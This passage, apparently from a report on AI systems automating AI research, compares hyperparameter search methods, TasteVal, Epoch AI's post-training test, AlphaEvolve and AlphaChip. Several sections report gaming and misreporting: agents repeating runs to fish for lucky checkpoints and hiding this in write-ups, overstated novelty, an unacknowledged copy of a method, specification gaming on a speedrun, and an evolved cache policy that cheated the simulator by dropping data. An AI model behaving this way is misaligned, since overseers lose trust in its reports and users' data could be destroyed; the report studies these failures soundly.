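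The differences near the top of the table are mostly too small to rank the methods. TPE beat the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 by 0.0002. With three repeats and standard deviations of 0.0019 and 0.0027, the standard error of this difference is about 0.0019, nearly ten times the difference. Centaur with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen was level with TPE. Centaur with Opus 4.6 beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive for so few repeats.

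The comparison leaves out the time and cost of running the language models, which favours the agents because TPE needs almost no computing. Other conditions put the agents at a disadvantage. The researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, and none of the language models had tools for looking things up or analysing code. The code-editing agent received the best script so far and a list of past results, and had to return a complete new script. The coding agents that people usually run with autoresearch can explore the code and fix their own errors before submitting a script.

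### Running out of memory

A run crashes if the combination of settings makes the model and its data too large for the GPU's memory, which the researchers capped at 80 gigabytes. Karpathy's default model has 8 layers and a width of 512. In his script, the width is the number of layers times another setting, so raising both settings to the top of their ranges gives 24 layers with a width of 3,072, and about 100 times as many weights in the layers as the default. A larger batch also takes more memory.

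Ferreira and colleagues gave every crashed run a score of 100, about a hundred times worse than any successful run. TPE and CMA-ES soon began to avoid the region where runs crashed. Both versions of LLAMBO received all or a large part of the list of earlier trials, including the crashes, but crashed about as often as random search. The researchers conclude that avoiding crashes matters more than trying a wide range of settings.

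Lost time can explain only a little of this. A crash took less than 30 seconds, so random search lost at most 2.7 of its 24 hours and still completed about 250 runs, compared with about 280 for TPE. The crashes are probably more a symptom than a cause, since a method that cannot learn from earlier runs which combinations are too big is unlikely to learn which ones train well. A low crash rate does not guarantee a good result, however. The agent with 14 hyperparameters crashed in only 1% of its runs because it hardly moved from the starting point.

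### Centaur

Centaur lets CMA-ES run the search and asks the language model for help on 30% of the trials. On those trials, the model receives:

- the candidate that CMA-ES proposes;
- the centre of the current search distribution, which is itself a complete list of settings;
- the step size, a single number for how widely CMA-ES is searching;
- the covariance matrix, a table showing which settings CMA-ES tends to raise or lower together;
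- the five best configurations so far and the last 20 trials.

The language model may accept the candidate or replace it, and CMA-ES learns from the result in either case. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen replaced the candidate every time, and the small one did so 95% of the time.

Language models are bad at extracting this information from a long list of trials, as the crash rates suggest, so the language model receives CMA-ES's summary of the list, which is only a few numbers. But CMA-ES treats the settings as bare numbers, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how such networks behave. In one trial, for example, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and an attention pattern in which every layer attends to the full text. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and gave every layer a short attention window, which saves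 memory and time. It also raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The result was the best in that search so far.

This was not typical of the language model's suggestions. In the same search, it made 88 of the 275 proposals and 6 of the 24 that set a new record. About 7% of its proposals set a record, compared with 10% of those from CMA-ES. The language model may help mainly by giving CMA-ES more trials to learn from. With this help, the standard deviation of CMA-ES's results over the three repeats fell from 0.0036 to 0.0005.

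The search did worse when the language model ran too many of the trials. When the 27-billion-parameter model took over 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, hardly better than the starting point. The small model did best with 10% of the trials, scoring 0.9744, close to the 0.9739 that Opus 4.6 reached with 30%. The 0.9744 is the best result from five shares tested and comes from only two repeats, so it may be partly luck. Even so, there is little evidence that Centaur needs a leading model. Ferreira and colleagues also did not test a version that hides the state of CMA-ES from the language model, so how much sharing that state contributes is unknown.

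### Changing code outside a fixed search space

TPE can only find good values for the settings it receives. It could not have added the missing scale factor in Karpathy's attention mechanism, because no setting controlled it. Supporters of agents can therefore argue that a contest over 14 hyperparameters does not test what agents are good at.

The scores partly support them. The same Qwen model reached 0.9904 when it could change only the 14 hyperparameters and 0.9814 when it could change anything, so the freedom helped it far more than any advantage in choosing hyperparameter values. But the freedom is useful only to a model that writes working code. The small Qwen stayed at 0.9910, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, produced scripts that failed in 87–94% of trials.

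Opus 4.6 could change anything in the script but did no better than TPE, which tuned only 14 numbers. On this task, good values for existing settings helped about as much as everything the agent found. The agent's edits can include changes to the same 14 constants, so the scores don't show how much of its gain came from new code. TPE was also faster than the agents with weaker models. The researchers estimate that the classical methods needed about a quarter of the time to match the code-editing agent with Qwen.

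But TPE had help from people. Karpathy's script already defined the important choices as named constants, and Ferreira and colleagues chose sensible ranges for them. Somebody has to do this work for each new program. The test also lasted only a day. A search over 14 numbers eventually runs out of improvements, and the researchers saw no meaningful ones after about 300 trials, whereas an agent can always change the program further. One compromise is to let an agent rewrite the code and a classical method tune the constants in each new version. Ferreira and colleagues suggest combining CMA-ES with a code-editing agent, but have not tested it.

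### Repeats and newer models

Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6 several times. In May 2026 Ferreira and colleagues increased the number of repeats to between five and eight, depending on the method, and added Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. They also published a caveat about the original three-repeat results. Both added models are now old too, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether TPE could keep up with the best agents of late 2026.

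Newer models have done well on similar tasks. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, researchers asked Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to reduce the time a network takes to learn to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with 94% accuracy on one GPU. Fable 5 outperformed the other two both in speed and in exploiting loopholes in the task.

In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect ran a test in which models including Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to improve a training method step by step, without internet access. The company found that the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No model produced a fundamentally new method, and the components of the best solutions all resembled published ones.

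### Choosing experiments: TasteVal

Research involves more than tuning, which means finding good values for settings or trying standard alternatives. Researchers also have to choose experiments, deciding what to test next on a problem and what to conclude from the results. Occasionally they invent a method that works and isn't already in the literature. Two studies from October 2026 tested how well language models do these harder parts.

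In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the choice of experiments. They wrote eight new research tasks on topics such as selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. They keep the tasks secret, but published one that they decided not to use. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of web text in nine languages from a pool ten times as large, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text as well as possible.

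To separate judgement from programming skill, they split the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results so that the Researcher can plan the next experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 GPU or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The Researcher sees its scores on one set of data, but the final score comes from a second set that it never sees.

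Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two worked on each task under the same limits and with the same coding agent, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the expert's best score took 40 hours of computing and a model matches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary.

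The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in the quality of the final results, which has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures can differ this much because progress usually slows towards the end of an attempt. An expert may spend the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, so a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score many hours earlier.

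Older models mostly tuned the hyperparameters of their first working solution. To see what newer models did, Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model search the literature and classify 540 final solutions. It labelled a solution "tuned" if it followed an existing recipe, "composed" if it combined published parts in a new way, "modified" if it changed the structure of a part, and "invented" if it contained a part with no precedent. Most solutions with a compute multiplier above 0.5 were composed, and none were invented. About 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts, including failed ones, contained no inventions either.

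However, the experts didn't invent anything for these tasks. Their solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. TasteVal therefore shows that models can beat experts at problems that experts solve by combining known methods. It provides little evidence about whether models could invent something if they had to.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. This matters less on these tasks, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to have quick scoring with little noise. When they withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the scores, so the lower figure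 understates how well the model would compare with experts who also lacked them. Four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely.

TasteVal also gives the Researcher a problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill closer to choosing the problem by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Human researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

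### Inventing a training method: Epoch AI's test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments and write up the results.

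Epoch AI compared each agent's method with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither agent's model had seen. Epoch AI measured each method's improvement over a strong existing baseline as a share of SDPO's improvement.

Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the permitted part of the method achieved only 15% after the same amount of training time. That part seems to copy older techniques that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

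Both agents overstated their results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the ones that happened to score well. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye removed the gains from these repeats from the scores. Both agents also presented the methods as newer than they were, so a laboratory would have to check such work carefully before using it.

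The agents had trouble carrying out this research as well as thinking of the idea. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score with an unacknowledged partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Fable 5 received the text of the paper and still fell short of the published result.

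### Why the two results differ

Lack of computing power is an unlikely explanation, because each agent in Epoch AI's test had 75 times as many GPU-hours as a Researcher in TasteVal. TasteVal's use of a separate agent for the programming also seems to matter little. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the jobs were split, a difference well within the margin of error. All their tasks ran on a single GPU, though, and programming may be a bigger obstacle in a larger project.

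The baselines were very different. In TasteVal, a model competed with one person who had at most five days and a single GPU. Epoch AI compared its agents with SDPO, a published success. Many human projects also fail to produce a technique that good, but researchers don't use those as baselines. A typical expert inventing a post-training method from scratch might not have reached 15% either, but Epoch AI's result does not include such an attempt.

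The two scores also measure different quantities. A compute multiplier of 2.3 measures how quickly a model reaches a result that an expert could reach too, while Epoch AI's 15% measures how good the result was. TasteVal's figures for final quality have improved much more slowly than its multipliers. A model can therefore be very efficient at finding the improvements that known methods offer and still make no further progress once it has used them up.

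*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long research and development tasks and found them better described as engineering optimisers than as full researchers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes a similar division of labour inside AI companies, in which agents run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

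Some of the gap may reflect the age of the models. Epoch AI's test did not include Opus 5.5, the best model in TasteVal, and Fable 5 and Sol are older than the leading models of late 2026. Repeating the test with newer models is difficult because their training data may include material about SDPO. A fair test needs an invention newer than that data. Epoch AI plans to repeat the exercise.

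## AlphaEvolve: faster kernels and fuller data centres

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has language models rewrite code and then scores the result, as an autoresearch agent does. It keeps a large collection of versions and can build on any of them, while an autoresearch agent keeps editing a single script. Google has used AlphaEvolve on the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres and on the code that trains its Gemini models.

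### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the method. An engineer supplies a working program and puts special comments around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The first version can be crude, for instance a function that always returns the same number. The engineer also writes the evaluator and can add background such as equations or research papers. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

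1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a piece of the existing code and gives the text that should replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent and runs the evaluator on the new program.
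5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced candidate programs quickly, and the slower but more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed a better one. AlphaEvolve can start by giving a program a quick test and go on to harder ones only if it does well, much as successive halving stops weak training runs early.

AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods to keep its programs varied. If it always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, the database would soon fill up with small variations on one idea. One method sorts programs by traits such as length and keeps the best of each type, so a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher. The other divides the programs into separate populations, or islands, so that one successful program doesn't take over everywhere at once. An edit that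 lowers the score can therefore survive until a later edit makes it useful, whereas autoresearch would discard it immediately.

AlphaEvolve needed 15 successive edits to turn an ordinary optimisation program into one that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. This work produced a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969.

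Novikov and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to see which mattered for this task. Results were clearly worse when every edit started from the original program, when the prompt contained no background, and when the system used only a small language model. Writing a new algorithm seems to need a stronger model than suggesting hyperparameter values, which a small model did well enough in Centaur.

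### Stranded resources in Google's data centres

Borg, the software that runs Google's data centres, assigns each job to a machine with enough free processor cores and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while many of its cores are idle, no other job can use those cores, which engineers call stranded resources.

Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 32 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it:

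| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 16 cores, 32 GB | 8 cores, 64 GB |
| Share of the free cores the job takes (c) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Share of the free memory the job takes (m) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Free after the job starts | 12 cores, 0 GB | 4 cores, 32 GB |
| Score under the evolved rule | −5.5 | −3.0 |

If the job runs on machine A, it uses up the memory, so no other job can use the remaining 12 cores. If the next job needs 12 cores and 24 GB, neither machine can run it, even though they have 20 cores and 64 GB free between them. If the first job runs on machine B instead, the second one fits on machine A.

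The rule that AlphaEvolve found calculates a score for each machine, and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 if the job takes equal shares of the free cores and the free memory, and to more if the shares differ. They come to 4.25 on machine A and 2 on machine B, which accounts for most of the difference in score. The first two terms are smaller on machines with more room, so if two machines suit a job's proportions equally well, the job goes to the one with more room.

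AlphaEvolve started from the rule Borg was already using, which also served as the baseline. The evaluator was a simulator that used past snapshots of the jobs and machines in Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues then tested the new rule on more recent data that the search had not used, and Google deployed it across all its data centres. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the post announcing the system, that the rule had been in use for more than a year by May 2025.

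This is good evidence by the standards of the field, since the baseline was a rule in daily use and Google measured the gain on the real system. However, Novikov and colleagues don't report how much capacity was stranded in total, so it isn't clear how much of the problem the new rule solves. The rule considers only ordinary processor cores and memory. The 0.7% is also a share of all Google's computing, so AI development gets only part of the benefit.

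Google preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning for this task because the evolved rule performed better and engineers can read and debug a few lines of code much more easily than a neural network. A bad rule would also do limited damage, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already determined can run a job.

### Tiling a matrix multiplication

Training a language model is largely matrix multiplication. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67 million numbers. At two bytes per number, two such matrices and their product need about 400 MB, too much for the small, fast memory next to a chip's arithmetic units. The program that carries out the multiplication, called a kernel, therefore cuts the matrices into rectangular blocks called tiles. It loads a tile from each matrix, multiplies them, adds the result to the matching tile of the product and moves on to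 the next pair.

Tile size affects the kernel's speed. With square matrices of side n and square tiles of side t, the kernel has to read about 2n³/t numbers from the slower memory. For n = 8,192, that is 8.6 billion numbers with tiles of side 128 and 4.3 billion with tiles of side 256. But the larger tiles take up four times as much fast memory and may not divide the matrix evenly. A matrix with 1,100 rows needs five rows of 256-wide tiles, the last of which is 70% empty. The best size also depends on the chip's multiplication unit, on other operations that need the same memory and on the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip.

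Engineers used to choose tile sizes either by running a search for every matrix shape, which interrupted research whenever a shape changed, or by writing a rule that calculates them for any shape, which took experts a long time. Google had AlphaEvolve write such a rule for an important kernel in Gemini's training. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs (Google's own AI chips), using matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users. The search used half of these shapes, and the final test used the other half. The kernel gives the correct product whatever the tile size, so a bad rule could only make it slower.

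The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Novikov and colleagues don't give the kernel's share of the training time, but Amdahl's law makes it possible to estimate it from these two figures. "23% faster" can mean two things:

- The kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second. Its running time then falls to 1/1.23 = 0.813 of the original, a saving of 18.7%. To save 1% of the total, it must have taken 0.01/0.187 = 5.3% of the training time.
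- The kernel's running time falls by 23%. It must then have taken 0.01/0.23 = 4.3% of the training time.

The kernel therefore took roughly 4–5% of the training time. The 1% may be rounded, and if the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the share could be anything from about 2% to 8%. The estimate also assumes that the average speed-up applies to the mixture of shapes in an actual training run. Eliminating the kernel's remaining running time would save only another 3–4% or so.

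The search also saved engineering time. Novikov and colleagues report that days of automated experiments replaced several months of dedicated work, while Google DeepMind's announcement gives the time replaced as weeks. This saving may matter more than the 1% in the long run, since engineers need new tiling rules when new chips arrive.

### FlashAttention

AlphaEvolve also worked on FlashAttention, a kernel that computes attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others. This time it edited code that a compiler had already generated and optimised. Engineers rarely change such code by hand because its format is meant for debugging and is hard to edit.

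Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sped up the kernel by 32%, and Google DeepMind reports up to 32.5%. AlphaEvolve also made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. The combined speed-up lies between those of the two parts and depends on how much time each took.

Unlike a change in tile size, an edit to compiled code can easily change the result, so the evaluator compared every candidate's output with the original code's on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare errors, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

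These figures apply to one configuration of one model running on GPUs. Google was using that model to answer users' requests, so the result makes it cheaper to run but doesn't shorten its training.

### Compilers and caches

A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system, which had earlier suggested a small change to a TPU circuit, had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Google's distributed database, Spanner, writes more data to storage than its users save, and AlphaEvolve also reduced the ratio of data written to data saved by 20%. If saving one gigabyte used to cause ten gigabytes of writing, it would now cause eight.

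According to the same report, AlphaEvolve found compiler strategies that reduce the storage space of software by nearly 9%. This figure probably comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), in which AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that LLVM, a widely used compiler, uses to decide when to inline a function. Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of that function's code, which makes some programs smaller and others larger. On more than ten of Google's programs, the evolved rule produced files 8.79% smaller on average than LLVM's handwritten rule did.

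But Google already had a neural network that made the same decision, which saved 8.52%. AlphaEvolve made the files only 0.3% smaller than the neural network did. Its rule is easier to maintain, at 143 lines of ordinary code. LLVM's handwritten rule has 2,115 lines, but it serves more purposes.

Chen and colleagues also tested a division of labour that would have suited the autoresearch task. The language model wrote a rule with some of the numbers left open, and Google's Vizier service searched for the best numbers. This made files more than 5% smaller within about five hours. When the language model also had to choose the numbers, the search took a day and a half to reach a 5.23% reduction. Using Vizier cut the share of failed candidates from over 65% to 13%, mainly because it could try many numbers in a rule that already worked.

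Using inlining to make programs faster was harder. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a rule that made programs 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule did, and a search with the newer Gemini 3 Pro hadn't beaten LLVM's rule after about a week. Chen and colleagues then let Gemini 3 Pro continue from the best rule that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found. This gave a speed-up of 0.61%, measured on LLVM's own C++ compiler.

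The 2026 report also mentions cache replacement policies that took two days to develop instead of months. A cache is a small, fast memory where a processor keeps data it may need again. When the cache is full, the replacement policy determines what to remove. A simple policy removes the data that has gone unused the longest. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write better policies for a simulated processor and counted how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle.

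A policy that took two days to evolve was 8.2% faster than the simple one on recordings of programs from Google's data centres, compared with 2.9% for the best earlier policy. That baseline was not very strong, because researchers had developed the earlier policies for other kinds of programs. One of them, Mockingjay, was the best policy on a standard set of test programs called SPEC 2006, but it was 9.5% slower than the simple policy on Google's programs. On SPEC 2006, where researchers had been competing for years, AlphaEvolve took 18 days to beat Mockingjay by 0.9%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that human designers had needed three to five times as long for comparable gains. All these results come from simulations, so the gains on a real chip could be different.

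### Outside customers and later systems

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects results from early users. Klarna, a payments company, tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The delivery company FM Logistic shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States used AlphaEvolve to write GPU kernels and tested them directly on its Frontier supercomputer.

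Customers reported these results themselves in an advertisement for the product, and most gave little detail about the baseline. Doubling the speed halved Klarna's total time, a far larger gain than the 1% for Gemini, but Klarna's original code probably had much more room for improvement than Google's.

Other groups have built similar systems, so the method doesn't depend on Google's own software. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names the open-source OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems.

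Later work extends the approach to new problems and to teams of agents. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) addresses data prefetching, or loading data into the cache before the processor requests it. In November 2026, Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* reported results from groups of agents that work with human experts on systems software and machine-learning engineering, among other subjects. In the same month, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush) described agent teams that improve algorithms for quantum computers. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a program, so it can rule out errors that tests on random inputs would miss.

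### The need for a fast automatic evaluator

AlphaEvolve can work on a problem only if the solution is a program, or something a program can produce, and another program can score it. The scoring has to be quick, because AlphaEvolve usually needs thousands of candidates. FunSearch, its predecessor at Google DeepMind, needed millions and could spend at most about 20 minutes on each. Novikov and colleagues consider 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible for AlphaEvolve if many machines share the work. Otherwise, scoring each generation of programs would take more than four days.

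The cache project ran into this limit. Simulating one program for the usual billion instructions could take more than 12 hours, and the simulator could not divide the work among processor cores. At that speed, 18 days would have allowed only about 36 rounds of edits, each building on the results of the last. Gupta and colleagues cut the simulations to at most 100 million instructions, so that each finished within an hour and up to 432 rounds were possible. The shorter simulation was a proxy objective, and some policies that did well on it did worse on longer runs, so the researchers repeated the final tests at full length.

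An evaluator also has to be hard to cheat. In an early experiment, AlphaEvolve produced a cache policy that seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3–4%. The policy sent some data past the cache, which the simulator didn't support, so the data disappeared. The simulated processor ran faster because it no longer had to write that data to memory. The simulator had a check for this, but a setting used to speed up the simulator had removed it. On a real computer, the policy would have destroyed users' data.

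The language models also sometimes wrote policies that broke the limits in their instructions, such as the maximum storage a policy may use. An automatic check could reject programs that were too long, but people still had to work out how much storage each final policy would need and whether engineers could build it. The scheduling and tiling projects needed less checking because Google had set them up so that every possible answer was safe.

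Writing the evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematical research, and found they spent many months working out which goals, constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Comparisons such as "days instead of months" may leave out some of this preparation. JetBrains, which makes programming tools and used AlphaEvolve to speed up its software, says its engineers are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

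These requirements exclude much of the work in AI development. AlphaEvolve can't run an experiment that needs a person in a laboratory, and no program can reliably score whether a research question is worth asking. A language model can grade some qualities that are hard to measure, such as a program's simplicity, but Novikov and colleagues did not design the system around such grades. Other scores take too long to obtain, such as those for a full-sized Gemini model trained with a new method.

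## AlphaChip: laying out chips by reinforcement learning

Chip designers may wait up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate a single layout, which is far too long for a search that needs thousands of candidates. AlphaChip, a reinforcement-learning system from Google, instead trains on a proxy objective that is much faster to compute. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in TPUs since 2020. Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, who led the project, later founded the chip-design company Ricursive Intelligence.

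### From circuit code to floorplan

Engineers first specify what a chip should do and choose its overall architecture. They then describe the circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which a synthesis tool translates into a netlist, a list of components and the wires that connect them. The netlist doesn't include the components' positions, which engineers choose during physical design. In the sequence given in *Placement in Advanced Technology Nodes* (Yu, 2021), physical design begins with floorplanning. Engineers then place the remaining components, distribute the clock signal, route the wires and correct signals that arrive too late. After final checks, they send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

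A large chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing units, which engineers lay out separately. A block can contain millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates, and up to a few hundred macros, which are much larger and mostly memories. Existing software places standard cells well because it can treat them as points. Macros take up so much room that each one restricts where the others can go, and their positions largely determine how good the rest of the layout can be. Engineers used to place macros by hand, over weeks or months.

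### Wire length, congestion and density

Signals take longer to travel along long wires and use more power, so a layout should keep connected components close together. Packing them too tightly causes other problems. Each part of the chip has room for a limited number of wires, and when too many have to cross the same area, a problem called congestion, some must take a detour or cannot get through at all. Areas with very high density, meaning that components fill a large share of the space, also leave no room for the small corrections that engineers make later.

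A net is a group of components that share a signal. To estimate how much wire it needs, engineers draw the smallest rectangle that contains all its components and add the rectangle's width and height. The result is the half-perimeter wire length (HPWL). AlphaChip measures it in grid cells and counts the cells at both ends:

HPWL = (x_max − x_min + 1) + (y_max − y_min + 1)

Suppose a net connects a component at (2, 3), another at (10, 4) and a macro at (6, 12). An engineer moves the macro down to (6, 6):

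| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 10 − 2 + 1 = 9 | 10 − 2 + 1 = 9 |
| Height | 12 − 3 + 1 = 10 | 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 |
| HPWL | 19 | 13 |

The move shortens the estimate by 32%. Moving the macro sideways between columns 2 and 10 would not change the estimate, since the rectangle would stay the same size. But most macros belong to many nets. If this one also shares a net with a component at (7, 10), the move raises that net's HPWL from 5 to 7, and the total saving falls from 6 to 4. A block has a huge number of nets, and moving a macro can shorten some while lengthening others.

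### Placing one macro at a time

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treat floorplanning as a game for one player, in which the pieces and the board differ from block to block. Before the game starts, a program divides the block into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average. It also groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters of closely connected cells. AlphaChip then works as follows:

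1. It takes the largest macro that it has not yet placed.
2. A neural network, the policy, gives every grid cell a probability.
3. AlphaChip rules out the cells where the macro would overlap another one or raise the density above 60%. It picks one of the remaining cells at random, according to their probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps until it has placed all the macros.
5. A force-directed method places the clusters of standard cells. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, makes overlapping components repel each other, and moves everything in small steps.
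6. AlphaChip calculates the reward for the finished layout.

The reward is zero after every move except the last, when it is

reward = −(wire length + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density)

Wire length is the HPWL of all the nets, scaled to a small number, with extra weight for nets that have many components. Congestion is the average over the most congested tenth of the grid. In eight runs on Ariane, an open-source processor, the averages were 0.120 for wire length, 0.972 for congestion and 0.573 for density. The reward was therefore about −(0.120 + 0.010 + 0.006) = −0.136, and wire length made up almost 90% of the penalty.

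Engineers can change the weights to suit a block. On one TPU block, raising the congestion weight from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced horizontal congestion from 0.30% to 0.06% but made the wires 5.5% longer.

Chip designers care more about power and the arrival times of signals than about wire length itself, but the reward includes neither. Only the commercial software measures them properly, and the policy needs tens of thousands of practice layouts. At 72 hours each, evaluating 10,000 layouts one after another would take 82 years. Mirhoseini and colleagues rely on shorter wires tending to improve both, and they check the final layout with the commercial software.

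Trying every arrangement is also impossible. There are more than 10^2,500 ways to place 1,000 clusters on a grid of 1,000 cells, compared with about 10^360 possible states in Go.

### How the network reads a netlist

AlphaChip describes each block as a graph so that its policy can work on new blocks, where positions memorised from an earlier block would be useless. The nodes are macros and clusters of standard cells, and the edges are the connections between them. An edge's weight halves with each register (a small storage element) that the signal passes through, and beyond four registers there is no edge.

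A graph neural network turns this graph into numbers that the policy can use. Each node starts with a list of 32 numbers calculated from its type, size and position. The network then repeats two updates:

- Each edge combines the lists of the two nodes it connects with its own weight.
- Each node replaces its list with the average of the lists on its edges.

After one round, a node's list contains information about its direct neighbours, and after two rounds it also contains information about those neighbours' neighbours. Components along the same signal path end up with similar lists. Mirhoseini and colleagues suggest that this is why the policy tends to place them close together.

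The researchers first trained the graph network on an easier task, predicting the wire length and congestion of a finished layout. The training data were 10,000 layouts of five TPU blocks, ranging from very bad to good. Then they removed the last layer, which made the predictions, and used the rest as the first part of the policy. The remaining layers of the policy turn the lists into a map of probabilities over the grid.

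### Training and pre-training

AlphaChip receives a reward only after the last move, so the reward alone doesn't show which moves were good. AlphaChip therefore has a second output, the value network, which estimates the final reward from a partial layout. The training algorithm judges each move by comparing the actual reward with this estimate.

The algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can shift at once. For each move, it maximises

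min(r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

Here r is the move's new probability divided by its old one, A estimates how much better the move was than the value network predicted, and "clip" keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good move had a probability of 10%, raising it to 12% improves the result, but raising it further adds nothing in that round. A single lucky layout therefore cannot change the policy much.

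Google pre-trained the policy on 20 TPU blocks, which took 48 hours on 20 GPUs. The policy can then lay out a new block in less than a second, and fine-tuning (further training on that block) improves the layout. In tests on four TPU blocks and Ariane, 12 hours of fine-tuning gave better layouts than 24 hours of training from scratch. Pre-training on 20 blocks also worked better than pre-training on two or five. With only two blocks, the policy soon began to memorise them and got worse at a block it had not seen.

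Pre-training can save time without leading to a better final layout. Goldie (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision-Making*, reports that after roughly 60 hours on another TPU block, a policy trained from scratch produced layouts about as good as those of a pre-trained policy.

### Results on five TPU blocks

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks not used in its pre-training. The main baseline was the layout Google's engineers had made for TPU v4, the previous generation. For AlphaChip's layouts, the researchers fixed the macros in place, then used commercial software to place the standard cells and measure the result.

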